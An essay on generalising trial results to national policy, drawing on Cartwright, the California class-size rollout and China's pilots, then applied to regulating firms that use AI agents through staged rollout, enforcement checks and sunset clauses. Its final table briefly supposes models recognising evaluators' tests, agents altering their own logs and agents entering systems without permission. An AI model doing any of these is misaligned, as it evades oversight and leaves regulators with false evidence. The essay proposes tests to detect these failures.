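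Local governments also tried harder during a test. They spent almost 5% more on the policy area concerned, but did not spend this extra money when the policy became national. The central government did not fully allow for either problem. For example, a policy was more likely to be adopted nationally if a pilot area received a windfall from land sales, although the windfall was not evidence that the policy worked. After adoption, places that resembled the pilot sites benefited more than others.

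Random assignment does not make the companies in a trial representative of the whole industry. If a regulator recruits only AI companies that are keen to impress it, the trial will measure the rule's effect on keen companies. Companies in both the treatment and control groups may also behave unusually well while the regulator is watching, which could hide part of the rule's effect.

### Does "it worked there" mean "it will work here"?

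The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks this problem affects almost every trial. In *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (2011), she accepts that an ideal trial can prove that a treatment helped some of the people in it. But this shows only that "it works somewhere", while a policymaker needs to know that "it will work for us". To get from the first claim to the second, the policymaker needs evidence that the treatment works in a wide range of conditions, that the new setting has the "helping factors" it needs, and that nothing there will overwhelm it. For instance, a magnet reliably attracts metal, but it will not lift wood or a piece of iron that is too heavy.

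*Evidence alone is not enough* (Hardie and Cartwright, 2012) describes how smaller classes raised reading scores in Tennessee, but failed when California introduced them quickly on a large scale. California's schools needed many more teachers, so they hired less experienced ones, and they took rooms from other activities that had helped children learn. Hardie and Cartwright recommend a "premortem", in which planners imagine that the policy has failed and ask how it happened. This is sensible and takes little effort, although explanations like the one for California are much easier to find after the failure.

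One reply is that researchers can design a trial to show how a policy works and what it depends on. Cartwright largely agrees, and in *The Limitations of Randomised Controlled Trials* she and the economist Angus Deaton recommend that researchers planning a trial investigate the factors that are likely to differ elsewhere. For example, if a national scheme could give outside evaluators only one week to test a system, a trial could give half of them one week and the other half four.

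Cartwright also allows an exception for trials whose participants are a representative sample of the people or places the policy will cover, but thinks such cases are rare. A government can create such a sample by choosing the trial firms at random from everyone a law would cover and requiring them to take part. This would work well against the bias in China's pilots, but it would not have solved California's problem. In a trial, 100 randomly chosen schools could still have hired enough good teachers, because the shortage appeared only when the whole state was hiring.

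### A procedure for AI rules

#### Compare the firms

The regulator should compare the trial firms with the firms that the national rule would cover, using any characteristics that could change the rule's effect. For a rule on AI agents, these include a firm's size, whether it has its own security staff, who supplies its agents and what the agents can do without permission.

Suppose a rule prevents five incidents a year at each large firm and one at each small firm. If 80% of the trial firms are large, the rule prevents an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 incidents per firm. If 20% of firms nationally are large, the average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. Medicare's actuary made this kind of adjustment for joint replacements. The adjustment works only if the trial included enough firms of each type. If the trial had no small firms, the regulator would have to guess the effect on them or run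 another trial.

#### Check what the regulator can do everywhere

A regulator that visited 100 firms every month during a trial may be unable to visit 5,000 under a national rule. Evaluators would be scarce even for a trial, and there could be too few for the whole country. The regulator might then have to start with the riskiest products. It could also shorten the tests, but it would then be adopting a rule that the trial had not tested.

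This invented example shows how much enforcement can matter. Firms that use AI agents average 10 incidents a year in which an agent enters a system without permission. A new rule makes staff approve each login to an outside system. If they really check the logins, the firm has four fewer incidents, but if they click "approve" without looking, it has no fewer. In the trial, with monthly visits, 90% of firms check properly. Nationally, with few visits, 50% do:

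effect in the trial = 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 fewer incidents per firm

effect nationally = 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 fewer incidents per firm

The rule's effect falls by 44% nationally, although checking a login works as well as before. Suppose also that the approval system costs every firm as much as 2.5 incidents would, whether or not its staff use it properly. The rule then produced a net gain equivalent to 1.1 incidents per firm in the trial, but it produces a net loss equivalent to 0.5 incidents per firm nationally. Because the rule prevents 4 incidents at each firm that complies, it is worth having only if more than 2.5 ÷ 4 = 62.5% of firms comply.

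The effect could fall further if the firms that stop checking are those that benefited most. Suppose half of all firms are careful and prevent two incidents each by checking, while the other half are careless and prevent six:

| Incidents prevented per firm | Trial, 90% comply | National, 50% comply |
|---|---|---|
| All firms benefit equally | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Careless firms benefit more but are the first to stop | 3.4 | 1.0 |

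In the bottom row, all the careful firms and 80% of the careless ones comply in the trial, but only the careful firms comply nationally. Multiplying the trial's result by 50/90 would give 1.9, almost twice the true effect.

The best time to find out whether a rule works with fewer inspections is during the trial, by giving some of the firms under the rule only as many visits as a national scheme could fund. Medicare cannot expand a payment test until its actuary has certified the costs. An AI law could similarly require an official outside the regulator to certify that the regulator has enough staff to enforce the rule at the level tested in the trial.

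Some effects may grow when a rule becomes national. A reporting rule, for example, may work better because each report can lead to a warning for more firms. Before expanding the rule, the regulator should write down whether it expects the effect to grow or shrink, and why.

#### Introduce the rule in randomly ordered stages

The regulator could divide the 5,000 firms at random into five groups of 1,000 and bring one group under the rule every three months. At 50% compliance, the first group would have about 2,000 incidents in its first three months, compared with about 2,500 in a group still waiting. Researchers would need to search the logs of only some firms. With 300 firms under the rule and 300 still waiting, they would probably have more than 80% power to detect the difference, provided that the firms' underlying incident rates did not vary by much more than half the average.

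The law should state in advance what would halt the expansion. In this example, the regulator might add the next group only if independent checks found at least 70% of firms complying, a little above the break-even point. Otherwise, it would have three months to improve enforcement. If that failed, the expansion would stop with 1,000 firms under a bad rule instead of 5,000. Any stepped rollout also needs a good reason for the delay, such as a shortage of inspectors.

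There are too few frontier developers to bring under a rule in stages, but a testing requirement could apply to a randomly chosen half of their releases before it applied to all of them.

#### Keep measuring

The English hospitals' reports of near-universal checklist use show why the regulator should not rely on firms' own reports. For a login rule, researchers could send harmless but suspicious requests to a random sample of firms and count how many the staff approve.

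Once the rule covers the last group, no control group remains. The regulator can still learn which details of the rule matter by continuing to vary them at random. It might visit a random half of the firms twice a year and the rest once, then compare compliance. This comparison can show whether the second visit is worth its cost, but not whether the rule as a whole still works.

#### Set a date for review or repeal

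A review clause requires the government to reconsider a rule by a certain date, but the rule continues unless someone changes it. Under a sunset clause, the rule expires unless the legislature renews it. A government can ignore a review, and opponents of a good rule can end it by blocking the renewal vote.

Whether a rule expires or stays in force by default at its review date should depend on which mistake would be worse. An expensive rule with uncertain benefits, such as compulsory approval of every login, should expire by default. A cheap rule that might prevent a catastrophe, such as keeping dangerous tests off the internet, should stay in force unless the review finds good reason to drop it. Results should be due several months before the review date so that legislators have time to use them.

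### When changes in AI call for a new test

A fixed review date may come too late for AI. But new models appear so often that if each one required a new trial, the testing would never end. A change matters if it removes something that the rule's effect depended on, one of Cartwright's helping factors. These are some likely cases:

| Change in AI systems | Result it puts in doubt | New test |
|---|---|---|
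| Models recognise many more of the evaluators' tests | Outside testing makes products safer | Compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in ordinary use |
| Agents request approvals faster than staff can read them | Human approval prevents incidents | Send suspicious requests and count how many staff approve |
| Firms replace single agents with large teams | Safeguards tested on one agent work | Repeat the test with teams at a sample of firms |
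| Agents take over the investigation of incidents | A 15-day deadline produces fuller reports than a 72-hour one | Assign the two deadlines again at a sample of firms |
| Agents become able to alter their own logs | Any result that researchers measured from those logs | Check the logs against records held by other organisations |

The law or the regulator should set numerical triggers for retesting the rule before it takes effect. These might include a doubling in the number of approvals per reviewer, or a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of tests that models recognise as tests. Without such triggers, supporters of the rule could dismiss any change as too small to matter, and opponents could claim that every new model had made the old evidence worthless.

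Most of these tests would be much smaller than the original trial, because each would check only one step in how the rule is supposed to reduce incidents. If staff at 100 firms had caught 80% of suspicious requests during the trial but now caught 30%, the regulator could conclude, without waiting for incidents to rise, that the rule had stopped working as intended.
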